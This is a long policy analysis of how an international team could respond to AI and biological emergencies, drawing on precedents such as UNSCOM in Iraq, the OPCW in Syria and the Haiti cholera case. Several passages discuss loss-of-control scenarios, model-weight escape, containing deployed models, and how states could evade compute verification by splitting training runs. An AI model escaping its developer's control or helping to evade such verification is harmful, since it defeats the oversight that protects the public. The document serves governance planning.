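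The UN at first denied that its troops were responsible. In May 2011, a panel of experts it had appointed reported that human waste had contaminated the stream with a South Asian strain of cholera, but blamed a "confluence of circumstances" rather than any person or group. That summer, geneticists showed that the bacteria in Haiti were almost identical to samples from Nepal. In 2013, the panel's members wrote that the peacekeepers were the most likely source.

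In November 2011, lawyers filed claims with the UN for 5,000 cholera victims. The mission's agreement with Haiti provided for a claims commission, but the UN had never set one up, in Haiti or anywhere else. After fifteen months, the UN answered that the claims were "not receivable" because considering them would involve reviewing political and policy matters. The victims sued in New York in October 2013. The UN did not appear in court, and the US government argued on its behalf that the UN was immune.

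The case depended on two sections of the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities. Section 2 grants the UN immunity, and Section 29 requires it to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private disputes. The victims argued that the UN could not claim immunity while ignoring its obligation to provide a way to settle disputes.

The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected this argument in *Georges v. United Nations* on 18 August 2016. It reasoned that Section 2 names one exception to immunity, an express waiver, and so rules out any others, and that nothing in the treaty makes immunity depend on Section 29. The victims also argued that the UN had forfeited its immunity by breaching the treaty, but the court replied that individuals cannot rely on such a breach unless a state has objected to it, and none had. The court also held that granting the UN immunity did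 not violate the American plaintiffs' constitutional right to go to court, since American law has always recognised various immunities.

The victims' lawyers did not appeal to the Supreme Court. A second group also lost in *LaVenture et al v. United Nations*, where it argued instead that the UN had waived its immunity in the 1990s by accepting liability for damage that peacekeepers cause without operational necessity.

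Philip Alston, a UN human rights expert, called the organisation's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". *Case of the Day* (2016), on the law blog Letters Blogatory, said he was clearly wrong about the law but agreed that the UN should offer the victims some remedy. The court's reading of the treaty is persuasive. It also means the UN keeps its immunity even if it breaks the promise that was meant to make immunity fair.

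The UN acknowledged its role in the outbreak the same week. On 1 December 2016 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, a month from the end of his term, apologised to the Haitian people before the General Assembly. "We simply did not do enough," he said, though he did not accept legal responsibility. He announced a $400 million plan, half to fight cholera and improve water supplies and half to help the people the epidemic had hurt most.

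The plan relied on voluntary donations and received few. By April 2020 the UN had raised about 5 per cent of the money and spent $3.2 million, according to a group of its own human rights experts. That spending amounts to less than four dollars for each recorded case. The money for victims went to community projects instead of individual payments.

Prevention would have been cheap. Testing the soldiers for cholera or giving them antibiotics before they left Nepal would have cost a few dollars each, and a properly built sewage system would have protected the river even if some were infected. A team that travels from one dangerous outbreak to the next would be more likely than ordinary peacekeepers to spread disease, so it would need to screen its staff and treat its waste before it did anything else. A team handling a dangerous AI model would have to be as careful with its laptops, since a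 specialist who took a copy of the model home for analysis could release it.

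## What the precedents imply for a team's mandate

This table compares the main precedents on the six questions. The cases have no common starting point, so each entry under "Speed" includes the point from which time is measured.

| Case | Who authorised it | Trigger | Powers | Consent | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Nobody, until Russia admitted scientists in 1992 | Anthrax deaths near a military laboratory | None | Refused for 13 years | 13 years from the leak | Scientists traced the leak in 1994 |
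| Iraq, 1991 | Security Council | Invasion of Kuwait and past use of chemical weapons | Inspect, remove, destroy | Under threat, after a defeat | 41 days from the resolution for the IAEA, 67 for UNSCOM | Most weapons gone; access collapsed in 1998 |
| North Korea, 1993 | IAEA | Samples that contradicted its declaration | Inspect | Given by treaty, then refused | Never | A bomb test in 2006 |
| Ghouta, 2013 | UN Secretary-General | Alleged chemical attack | Interview and take samples | Case by case | 5 days from the attack | Proof of use, but no named culprit |
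| Syria's arsenal, 2013 | OPCW and Security Council | The Ghouta attack | Inspect, remove, destroy | Under threat of bombing | 41 days from the attack | Declared stock gone; some stayed hidden |
| Eastern Congo, 2013 | Security Council | Rebels' capture of Goma | Attack armed groups | Government willing | 8 months from the capture | Rebels beaten, but back in 2021 |
| Wuhan, 2021 | WHO's member states | Pandemic of unknown origin | Joint study | On China's terms | A year from WHO's first question | Origin unresolved |
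| Zaporizhzhia, 2022 | IAEA, with both governments | Seizure and shelling of a nuclear plant | Watch and advise | Case by case | 6 months from the seizure | Staff still there; no serious release |
| Congo, 2026 | Health ministry, through WHO | Confirmed Ebola outbreak | Help on request | Government willing | 3 days from the announcement | Second-largest Ebola epidemic |

These are the nearest cases available, not a fair sample of emergencies, so we can't calculate a success rate from them. But teams had the power to destroy weapons only in Iraq and Syria, where the Security Council backed the work and neither government thought it could safely refuse. The brigade in Congo could use force, but only against rebels the government also wanted to defeat.

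Elsewhere, the speed of a response depended mostly on what the host government wanted. Congo's health ministry wanted help in 2026 and received it within days, while China spent months settling terms and North Korea never opened the two sites. No team entered a permanent member of the Security Council against its will.

### The trigger, and the problem of false alarms

A response team should need little evidence to ask questions. WHO can ask a government about a rumour, and little is lost if the rumour is false. Sending people in requires stronger grounds, which AI law has hardly begun to define.

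*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), the most careful attempt so far, proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. Three kinds of event would be enough even before anyone was harmed: a model helping someone with a weapon of mass destruction, a model's weights leaving the developer's systems, and the developer losing control of a model. The idea comes from WHO's list of diseases that a government must report from the first case.

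Existing laws mostly count an event as an incident only after it causes harm, but copies of a stolen model could spread widely before anyone is hurt. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, the escape of a model's weights is a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU's AI Act also requires harm in nearly every category of incident.

Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents. Under the criteria, five warranted escalation, two warranted an alert, and three, including an alleged ricin plot, warranted no international response. The first criterion is whether AI helped to cause the incident, so a team that also covered biology would need another way to handle plots in which AI played no clear part. Another criterion groups incidents with a common cause, which might have helped OpenAI's staff in 2026, when they treated a series of related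 warnings as separate problems.

Even a well-written trigger will go off mostly by mistake if violations are rare. Suppose monitors watch 1,000 data centres, one of which is breaking the rules. They detect a violator 95 per cent of the time and wrongly flag an innocent site 2 per cent of the time. They can expect 0.95 real alarms and 999 × 0.02, or about 20, false ones. The chance that any one alarm is real is

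0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 19.98) ≈ 4.5 per cent,

or about 1 in 22. A team that seized every site with an alarm would seize about 21 innocent ones for each guilty one. If all the sites were in one country, a single round of checks would use up the 20 challenge inspections a year that the MIRI draft treaty allows there.

A second, independent check of the same quality would make alarms much more reliable. Both checks would flag the violating site about 90 per cent of the time (0.95²) and would together flag an average of only 0.4 innocent sites (999 × 0.02²), so about 69 per cent of double alarms would be real. Requiring both alarms would raise the chance of missing the violation from 5 to about 10 per cent. But two sensors that both measure electricity would probably raise a false alarm over the same legitimate job.

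Trade records would make a better second source. According to the UN's summary of UNSCOM's work, from 1996 Iraq and its suppliers each had to notify inspectors of any goods with possible weapons uses. This gave inspectors two accounts to compare. A similar rule could cover AI chips.

In his paper on the coordination gap, Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a system's credibility and build pressure to relax its standards. A response team should therefore answer a first alarm with questions and a second with an inspection, and consider harsher measures only after the inspectors report their findings.

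### How much power, and agreed by whom

International teams have a long history of providing help and carrying out inspections, and destruction has worked in rare conditions. There is very little experience of the level in between, which is ordering work to stop. Outside Iraq, no international team in these cases could give a company or laboratory that order. The orders that stopped AI systems in 2026 came from OpenAI and the US government. An AI team would need the power to order a halt more than any other, and that power would be almost new for an international body.

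A mandate may be easier to get if the team does not have to enforce it. Gruetzemacher thinks governments and companies could install automatic circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, whereas planning to fight a hostile system would need approval at the national security level. He also points out that containing a system that has spread abroad requires either coordinating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. A team could ask a national authority to use a circuit breaker that is already in place, which is a much smaller concession than admitting foreign soldiers.

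The inspection rights that Iraq accepted in May 1991 are a good precedent. Inspectors could move without notice, visit any number of sites at once, copy any record, conduct interviews, and take samples abroad for analysis. An AI team would want nearly all of these rights, especially access to training logs. But taking a sample of an AI model means copying it, so the team would have to test models on site.

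The precedents give mixed evidence on how much advance consent is worth. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides the strongest right to enter a suspected site, but no member has ever used it. WHO has no right of entry, yet its outbreak network has made about 3,600 deployments. When advance consent is voluntary, the countries that give it are not the ones where it is most needed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes of the IAEA's Additional Protocol that the states that cause most concern can decline the most intrusive inspections.

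Advance consent is most clearly useful for administrative matters such as visas, immunity and the import of equipment, which held up the mission in Syria. These are also the easiest terms to get a government to sign.

Access to AI companies would be much harder to agree on. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), argues that China cannot accept outsiders' access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. Belfield suggests a narrower inspection, in which inspectors would check randomly chosen chips and racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. They would learn less, but a government could agree to it without showing anyone its models.

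Some influential people in China want governments to prepare for AI emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* records that Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan were among the experts who called in September 2024 for governments to set up institutions for such emergencies.

### Deadlines and the cost of delay

An outbreak that doubles every three days grows by a factor of 2^(t/3) in t days. In 30 days it doubles ten times, so one case becomes 1,024. The same formula shows what some of the delays in the precedents would have cost:

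| Delay | Days | Growth in cases |
|---|---|---|
| WHO's first supplies to Congo, 2026 | 3 | 2 times |
| A chemical weapons challenge inspection, at its slowest | 5 | 3 times |
| UNMOVIC's return to Iraq, 2002 | 19 | 81 times |
| One month | 30 | 1,024 times |
| First inspectors in Syria, 2013 | 41 | 13,000 times |

No outbreak keeps up that pace for long, because people change their behaviour and the virus runs out of people to infect. Many outbreaks also spread more slowly. Ebola cases in West Africa doubled roughly every two to four weeks in 2014. With a doubling time of 20 days, cases grow a little less than threefold during a month's delay. A 48-hour deadline is therefore vital against a fast respiratory virus but only useful against Ebola. At the three-day pace, each day saved cuts the number of cases when the team arrives by about a fifth.

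Deadlines for the host state have had mixed results. Resolution 687 gave Iraq 15 days to declare its weapons, according to the UN's *Chronology of Main Events*. Iraq replied on the last day and denied having a biological programme. Syria also missed deadlines, but the size of the shortfall was publicly known. On 4 June 2014 Sigrid Kaag, head of the OPCW-UN Joint Mission, told the Security Council that 7.2 per cent of the declared material was still at one site.

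Deadlines help when there are tonnes or munitions to count, but they don't make a government honest, and they have little effect without a penalty for missing them. According to the UN's chronology, the Security Council demanded immediate access for inspectors in Iraq on 12 June 1996, and Iraq turned another team away the next day.

### Staff

A serious inspectorate need not be very expensive. More than 1,000 people from over 40 countries served on UNSCOM's inspection teams, and UNSCOM spent $25 million to $30 million a year. Governments also lent it aircraft, equipment and people, which the UN valued at about twice that amount, so the total was perhaps $75 million to $90 million a year at 1990s prices. AI specialists would cost more, but the total would still be small for the governments concerned.

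The precedents give less clear guidance on whom to employ. UNSCOM got skilled people quickly by borrowing staff from governments, although this also let American intelligence infiltrate it. The UN employees who replaced the borrowed staff had no national employer to serve, but the OPCW's experience shows that permanent inspectors can get out of practice at emergency work. SHIRBRIG's permanent planners were more useful than the battalions countries had promised it. A small permanent core with a roster of outside specialists looks like the best compromise, as long as the specialists train with the core and their employers have agreed to release them.

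Chatham House suggests starting with rapid-response teams drawn from the AI safety institutes of allied countries. These could build on groups whose members already trust each other, such as the G7 or the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing arrangement among five English-speaking countries. Such teams would be quicker to set up and could work well among allies, but it is hard to imagine China admitting one, particularly after what happened in Iraq.

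### Ending the mission

Syria was supposed to be free of chemical weapons by 30 June 2014. In May 2026 the OPCW was still submitting the monthly reports that its members ordered in 2013, most recently *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reports that the hidden munitions disclosed that month were outside the 26 locations Syria declared in 2013. Even Syria's new ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

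Iraq had a similar problem because it had destroyed weapons in secret. In a 1997 letter to the Security Council, quoted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, it said the destruction was "entirely unrecorded". A mission that can end only when somebody proves that nothing is left may never end, and the host state has little reason to keep cooperating.

UNSCOM's mandate had no expiry date, so any permanent member could veto an attempt to close it. An expiry date avoids this problem but lets a single permanent member end the mission, as Russia did when it vetoed the renewal of the mechanism that named the attackers in Syria. It is probably best to finish in stages. The main team would leave once it had dealt with everything on the declared list, a few monitors would stay, and the host would get some reward at each stage. The team could return if new evidence emerged.

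### A draft mandate in two emergencies

A mandate based on these cases might have six clauses:

1. The team acts at a government's request, or when two independent sources point to a listed event, such as the escape of a dangerous pathogen or a training run above an agreed limit.
2. It may help and inspect. It may ask the national authority to halt the work for 72 hours. It may remove or destroy things only if the host agrees or the Security Council orders it.
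3. States agree to entry, visas and immunity when they join.
4. An advance party arrives within 48 hours, and the host admits it within another 24.
5. A permanent core of about 50 people runs the team and draws on a trained roster.
6. The mission ends after 90 days unless the host or the team's governing body extends it.

In the first scenario, a modified respiratory virus escapes from a private laboratory in a country that has joined. The government knows of eight cases, which are doubling every three days, and asks for help. When the advance party lands two days later, there are about 13 cases. After ten days of negotiating visas, immunity and costs, there would be about 81. At 20 contacts per patient, the team would then have to trace 1,620 people instead of 260.

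The mandate suits this case well, but the company may not cooperate even if the government does. The owner may fear lawsuits and shred the logbooks, so the host government needs a law that lets its own officials seal the building before the foreign team arrives. The response also depends on the company telling the government about the accident, and the 48 hours do not start until somebody does.

Suppose that satellite pictures and purchase records point to a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100 chips in a country that refuses to admit anyone. The cluster is suspected of training a model above the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. At the draft's assumed chip speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cluster performs 10¹⁹ a second and reaches the limit in 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. The run would be illegal and possibly finished before the advance party landed. With 1,000 chips, reaching the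 limit would take nearly 12 days, but the team would still be refused entry.

A bigger run would leave more time. The same 10,000 chips would need about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, which is long enough for an inspection if someone could compel the host to allow it. UNMOVIC started work in Iraq 19 days after a unanimous resolution, which had taken weeks to negotiate.

The evidence would also be open to dispute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a government could split a training run among several smaller data centres, or blur the difference between training a model and using one. It estimates that the more effective checks will take at least two years to develop. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining satellite and infrared images with suppliers' records, whistleblowers and checks of building designs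 for hidden rooms. It suggests that whistleblowers and chip tracking could still help if training were spread over small clusters.

Under the draft mandate, the team could publish its evidence, ask governments to cut off the supply of chips and report the refusal to the Security Council, but none of these steps would stop the run. A clause allowing forced entry would not help much either, because nobody would enforce it against a strong state. It would also make the country in the first example less likely to join, since every site it declared might become a target. It would be better to put assistance and compulsion in separate agreements, so that disputes over compulsion do not delay help for governments that want it.

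### Does it help to build the institution first?

A standing team is worth having only if institutions that exist before a crisis respond better than improvised ones. A Chatham House study of three crises concludes that they do. In 2008, central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies already existed and acted quickly to contain the financial crisis. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day, and private firms responded with Britain's recently created National Cyber Security Centre. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries mostly improvised, and the study finds that few lasting international reforms followed.

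The conclusion is plausible, but these cases don't establish it. According to the study, the 2008 response also benefited from well-understood causes, concentrated authority and harm to every major economy, so we can't tell how much the existing institutions contributed. An independent researcher stopped WannaCry by buying a domain name. WHO was more than 70 years old when COVID-19 arrived, and the study attributes its failure to a lack of enforcement power and earlier weakening. That explanation is fair, but it means that an institution's powers matter at least as much as its existence. The study also deals mainly with whether crises produce lasting rules, rather than whether anyone responds well while they are happening.

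Iraq is a better test because both inspection missions worked in the same country and did much of the same work. UNSCOM, which started from nothing, took 67 days from the resolution to its first inspection, while UNMOVIC, which already had trained staff, took 19. Iraq feared an invasion in 2002, but it had just lost a war in 1991, so military pressure alone is unlikely to explain the difference. WHO's faster response to Ebola in 2026 than in 2014 also suggests that preparation saves time, though speed alone did not contain the epidemic.

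Sometimes the only preparation needed is a finished text. Chatham House gives the example of an American-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. The draft was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. A mandate for a response team could also be drafted early and kept, at almost no cost, until governments are ready to adopt it.

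A team also risks preparing for the wrong crisis. Influenza topped Britain's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020, and plans made for it did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue against planning for whichever threat looks most likely. It borrows a method from defence planning, in which planners start with a wide range of scenarios and work out what a government would need to be able to do in each.

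A capability here is an action paired with a target, such as containing a deployed model. Raters ask whether a scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score how well it would work and how much harm it would do. The full scheme has 65 capabilities and nearly 30 scenarios, which cover loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and cyber attacks.

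So far the team has rated only 13 capabilities, with at most two raters for each. Governments would need to prepare all but one of them in advance. In loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 were indispensable at once, so a government missing one might find the others useless. Joint international action and mobilising institutions came near the top of almost every ranking. But when the raters counted only measures that would change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios and containing deployed models in 32 per cent.

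These are a few people's judgements about events that have not happened, and Mengesha and colleagues treat them as tentative. The ratings are also of national governments rather than an international team. Still, they give a reason for a team to practise a complete response, from detection to shutdown, instead of focusing on recruiting impressive specialists. The paper is less reliable on history. It cites Chatham House for the view that the response networks in all three crises formed during the crisis, which is hard to reconcile with the Chatham House study's account of 2008.

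### One team or two

A single team for AI and biology would use the same lawyers, aircraft, communications and host-state agreements for both kinds of incident. It would respond to more emergencies than either of two separate teams, so its staff would get more practice. It would also be ready for a case that involves both fields, such as an AI model that has helped somebody make a pathogen. If there were two teams, the biologists might have access only to the patient and the engineers only to the chat logs, and each team might wait for the other.

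A biological team needs doctors, protective equipment and the trust of local people, while an AI team needs engineers who can read a company's logs and stop a system within hours, often without travelling. In the pilot ratings, 62 per cent of the combinations tested for loss of control involved a capability that governments would need but could not improvise, compared with 38 per cent for AI-enabled biological attacks. Existing health institutions can absorb some of the biological work, but an AI team would have much less to build on.

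Politics is a stronger reason to separate the AI and biological mandates. The governments that most resist AI inspection might still want help with an outbreak, and they should not have to accept inspection to get it. A health team that also had powers over AI companies would face opposition it could otherwise avoid.

In the same pilot, scenarios within one class differed about as much as the classes did from one another, which is an argument against dividing a mandate so neatly by class. Responses to a deliberate attack and an accident may need to differ more than responses to an AI emergency and a biological one.

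Past missions have linked two organizations without fully merging them. UNSCOM and the IAEA divided the work in Iraq under one resolution, and in Syria, Kaag reported to the heads of both the UN and the OPCW. The best choice is probably two specialist teams with separate mandates and a small shared office for transport, legal agreements and joint exercises. The office should also have a duty officer who can call out both teams when an incident involves both an AI model and a pathogen.

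## Who could legitimately authorise an intervention, and who would hold the team to account

A government can authorise an intervention by inviting the team in. But it may not do so if it is hiding the danger, causing it or refusing to believe in it. To enter without an invitation, the team would need a good justification, a lawful order and someone to answer to afterwards.

### The case for acting without consent

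The argument for a coercive team has four premises:

1. Some projects endanger everyone, including people with no say in them.
2. The states where these projects take place may fail to stop them.
3. Prevention has to come before the harm.
4. A shared body would do this better than states acting alone.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known account of how a project could endanger everyone. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (good) or grey (mixed), but a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15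 per cent of humanity, or something comparably bad. In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and motives vary so much that somebody will always want to do harm.

The risk of a catastrophe rises quickly with the number of people who could cause one. If N people each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a million people, each with a one-in-a-million probability, that is about 63 per cent. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that his hypothesis is false.

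In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by contrast, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict who may have the technology, because restrictions concentrate power. One reply is that governments can do both, and that defences might come too late against a fast-spreading engineered virus. But deciding which laboratory to enter requires evidence about a particular project, not just a general worry that some technology could devastate civilisation.

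Bostrom's argument also requires much more than a response team. To stop individuals with a cheap and terrible weapon, he imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones. He acknowledges that this could help a tyrant. A team that flies to a site is useful only against dangers that still need a large laboratory or data centre.

A government would normally stop a dangerous project on its own soil if it believed in the danger, since its citizens would probably die first. A country with 4 per cent of the world's population might suffer only about 4 per cent of the deaths in a global catastrophe, while keeping most of the project's profit and military advantage, but even that share of the deaths would be a national calamity. Governments are more likely to fail to act because they don't believe in the danger, or because they fear that a rival will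 carry on. Independent specialists who could convince them might therefore achieve more than soldiers.

Acting before harm occurs means using force against people who have not yet hurt anyone. The philosopher David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), warned that a general right to do this would make wars too common, because rivals always look dangerous to each other. Defenders of prevention can answer that ordinary law already works this way. Police stop drunk drivers before they hit anybody, and regulators close unsafe reactors. That argument works well for halting a training run, which the company can restart if the team was wrong, but poorly for bombing a building with people inside.

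A shared body may be slow, timid or dominated by its strongest members. In 2003 the Security Council did not authorise the invasion of Iraq, and the weapons of mass destruction cited to justify it turned out not to exist. But in 1994 the Council cut the UN peacekeeping force in Rwanda during a genocide. A shared body seems better at refusing to authorise mistaken interventions than at acting when intervention is needed.

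### Four possible authorisers

| Authoriser | Legal basis for acting | Who can block it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Chapter VII | Any permanent member | Iraq, 1991 |
| Treaty body | Consent given in advance | Whoever the voting rules allow, and in practice the host | African Union and Burundi, 2015 |
| Coalition of states | Self-defence, if it applies | Each member, for its own forces | Kosovo, 1999 |
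| Host state alone | Its own sovereignty | The host | Ebola in Congo, 2026 |

The Security Council has the clearest legal power to override a government, but it has barely considered how that power applies to AI. *Aware but Unwired*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the Council as designed for identifiable actors and attributable conduct, whereas AI incidents often involve private companies and disputed responsibility. The paper finds that the application of Article 39, which covers threats to the peace, to AI remains underdeveloped. It also notes that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated body, and recommends regular briefings and better use of existing tools. These steps are realistic, but they would leave the Council to decide in the middle of an emergency what counts as a threat.

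A treaty body can act without the UN Security Council if its member states have agreed to let it intervene. The African Union's founding treaty allows the union to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. In December 2015, as political killings mounted in Burundi, the union's own security council authorised 5,000 troops and gave the government 96 hours to accept them. Burundi had accepted this power by joining the treaty, but it refused the troops, and a month later the African heads of state decided not to send them against its will.

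A coalition can move faster because it needs only willing members. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop its attacks on Kosovo Albanians, without the Security Council's approval. An independent commission later judged the campaign illegal but legitimate. But Russia cited Kosovo in 2014 to defend its annexation of Crimea, and a coalition that bombed a data centre on its own authority would give other states a similar excuse.

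The host state is the best party to authorise an intervention when it is willing, since it can give the team legal powers over a company, call out its own police and withdraw permission if the team misbehaves. Relying on its consent does not work when the threat is the government's own weapons programme. A sensible order would be to ask the host first, then rely on a treaty for inspections and requests to halt, and leave force to the Security Council. Under this arrangement, nobody would use force in many cases where it was justified.

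### The argument over the veto in 1946

Governments were arguing over this problem within a year of the UN's foundation. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to put nuclear energy under an International Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Any dangerous national project would be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge intentions.

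Baruch insisted that violators face swift punishment and that no permanent member could use its veto to escape it. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan under which states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones. He refused to weaken the veto. The Soviet Union was usually outvoted at the UN in those years, so it expected the United States and its friends to control any majority vote. Under Baruch's plan, the Americans would also keep the bomb while the Soviet Union had to stop trying to build one. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union never accepted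 it, and tested a bomb in August 1949.

Dean Acheson, the American official who had overseen an earlier version of the plan, thought the fight over the veto was unnecessary because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rule. He had a point, since abolishing the veto would not let a response team into a country whose army could keep it out. But it would let the other states make a formal finding against that country, which could matter for sanctions.

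### Buchanan and Keohane's penalties for being wrong

After the invasion of Iraq, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed rules for preventive force, meaning military action against a harm that is neither under way nor imminent. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they argue that such action can be justified to protect people's basic rights from massive harm, but only within institutions that hold states to account before and after they use force.

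Under Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, a state that wants to attack first must present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to later review. After the attack, an impartial commission examines what the attackers found and whether they used reasonable force. If the threat was not real, the attackers must compensate the victims and face penalties. States that opposed an action that later proved justified are also held accountable. Buchanan and Keohane would like to remove the veto from these decisions. Because the states that hold it are unlikely to agree, the scheme lets a state take its case to a coalition of democracies as a fallback, under the same rules of review.

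The review afterwards is the scheme's best idea, because in 2003 nobody had to pay for being wrong about Iraq's weapons. Its effect depends on the size of the feared harm, though. Suppose a state expects to lose H if it ignores a real threat and C if it attacks a false one. It has reason to attack when the probability of a real threat exceeds

C ÷ (C + H).

With C at 1 and H at 9, the state should attack at any probability above 10 per cent. A penalty that doubles C raises that threshold to about 18 per cent, which is a useful restraint. But if the state thinks H is 1,000, the same penalty raises the threshold only from about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, so it would hardly restrain leaders who sincerely fear extinction. For AI, checking the evidence before an attack would therefore do more good than punishing the state afterwards.

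The philosopher Steven Lee challenged the morality of the proposal in a 2005 exchange with its two proponents. A fair procedure may reduce mistakes, but it does not obviously remove the wrong of killing people in a country that has attacked no one. It is also unclear who would collect compensation from the United States, Russia or China. A deposit paid before the operation would help with smaller states, but a great power would probably refuse to pay one.

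*Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2011) proposes a more modest arrangement, in which a democracy that feared a coup or mass atrocities could sign a contract authorising chosen outsiders to intervene under stated conditions. If the Security Council failed to act, the outsiders could do so with the country's prior consent.

Cyprus shows how such a contract can go wrong. In 1960 it accepted a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey act to restore its constitutional order. After a Greek-backed coup in 1974, Turkey invoked the treaty and invaded, and it still has troops there. A modern contract would need narrow conditions for intervention, a deadline for leaving and more than one guarantor. It could suit a small democracy that wanted to promise access to its high-security laboratories after an accident. It would not cover China, which is not a democracy, and the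 United States would have no reason to sign.

### States that act alone

Supporters of unilateral action can point out that these institutions did not stop Iraq from acquiring a reactor. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Israel argued that it could not wait, because bombing a running reactor would have spread radioactive material. Anyone trying to stop a dangerous model before its training finishes would face a similar deadline. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 and said Iraq was entitled to redress, which Israel never paid.

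The raid removed one route to a bomb and seems to have pushed Iraq towards another. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that Iraq's nuclear weapons effort had lacked direction before the attack, and that the reactor, under French and IAEA supervision, was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. Afterwards Saddam Hussein launched a secret programme to enrich uranium, the one whose calutrons inspectors chased in 1991. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected, claimed that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000. Hamza is not an entirely reliable witness, but the shift to uranium enrichment is well established.

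Israel's defenders reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait, nine years after the Osirak raid. The raid may have bought time, though the reactor might never have produced a weapon. Their case is stronger in Syria, where Israel destroyed what was very likely a secret reactor in 2007 and no evidence has emerged that Syria built another. So a strike can work, particularly against a project that depends on one building and foreign help. But inspectors then lose whatever cooperation they had, as the strikes on Iran have shown.

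In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang applied this thinking to AI. They describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb the data centre if nothing else worked. The three think the great powers are already roughly in this position. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and opening projects to some inspection.

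The threat of sabotage deserves serious consideration because it needs no vote or treaty and is the only plan here that could restrain the United States and China without their permission. But nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation for an attack that everybody can see, while a government considering sabotage would have to judge when a rival's secret research had become intolerable. If it guessed wrong, it might start a war with a nuclear power over a model that did not pose an intolerable threat. Companies that expected sabotage would also hide their work, making these judgements less reliable. A trusted inspectorate could reduce the risk of such mistakes, even between rivals who reserved the right to act alone.

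### What governments and companies told the UN in September 2026

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Many speakers wanted international controls, but very few wanted an authority that could enforce them.

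The most developed request from governments came on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) was signed by leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and by the president of the European Commission. They asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The power to convene states is much weaker than the power to order a stop. None of the Security Council's five permanent members was among these first signatories.

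The next day Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for AI risk with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). President Trump said in the same debate that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said the Department of Justice would watch the technology instead, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported. In 1946, when the United States could usually count on a majority, it had wanted an international authority with no veto.

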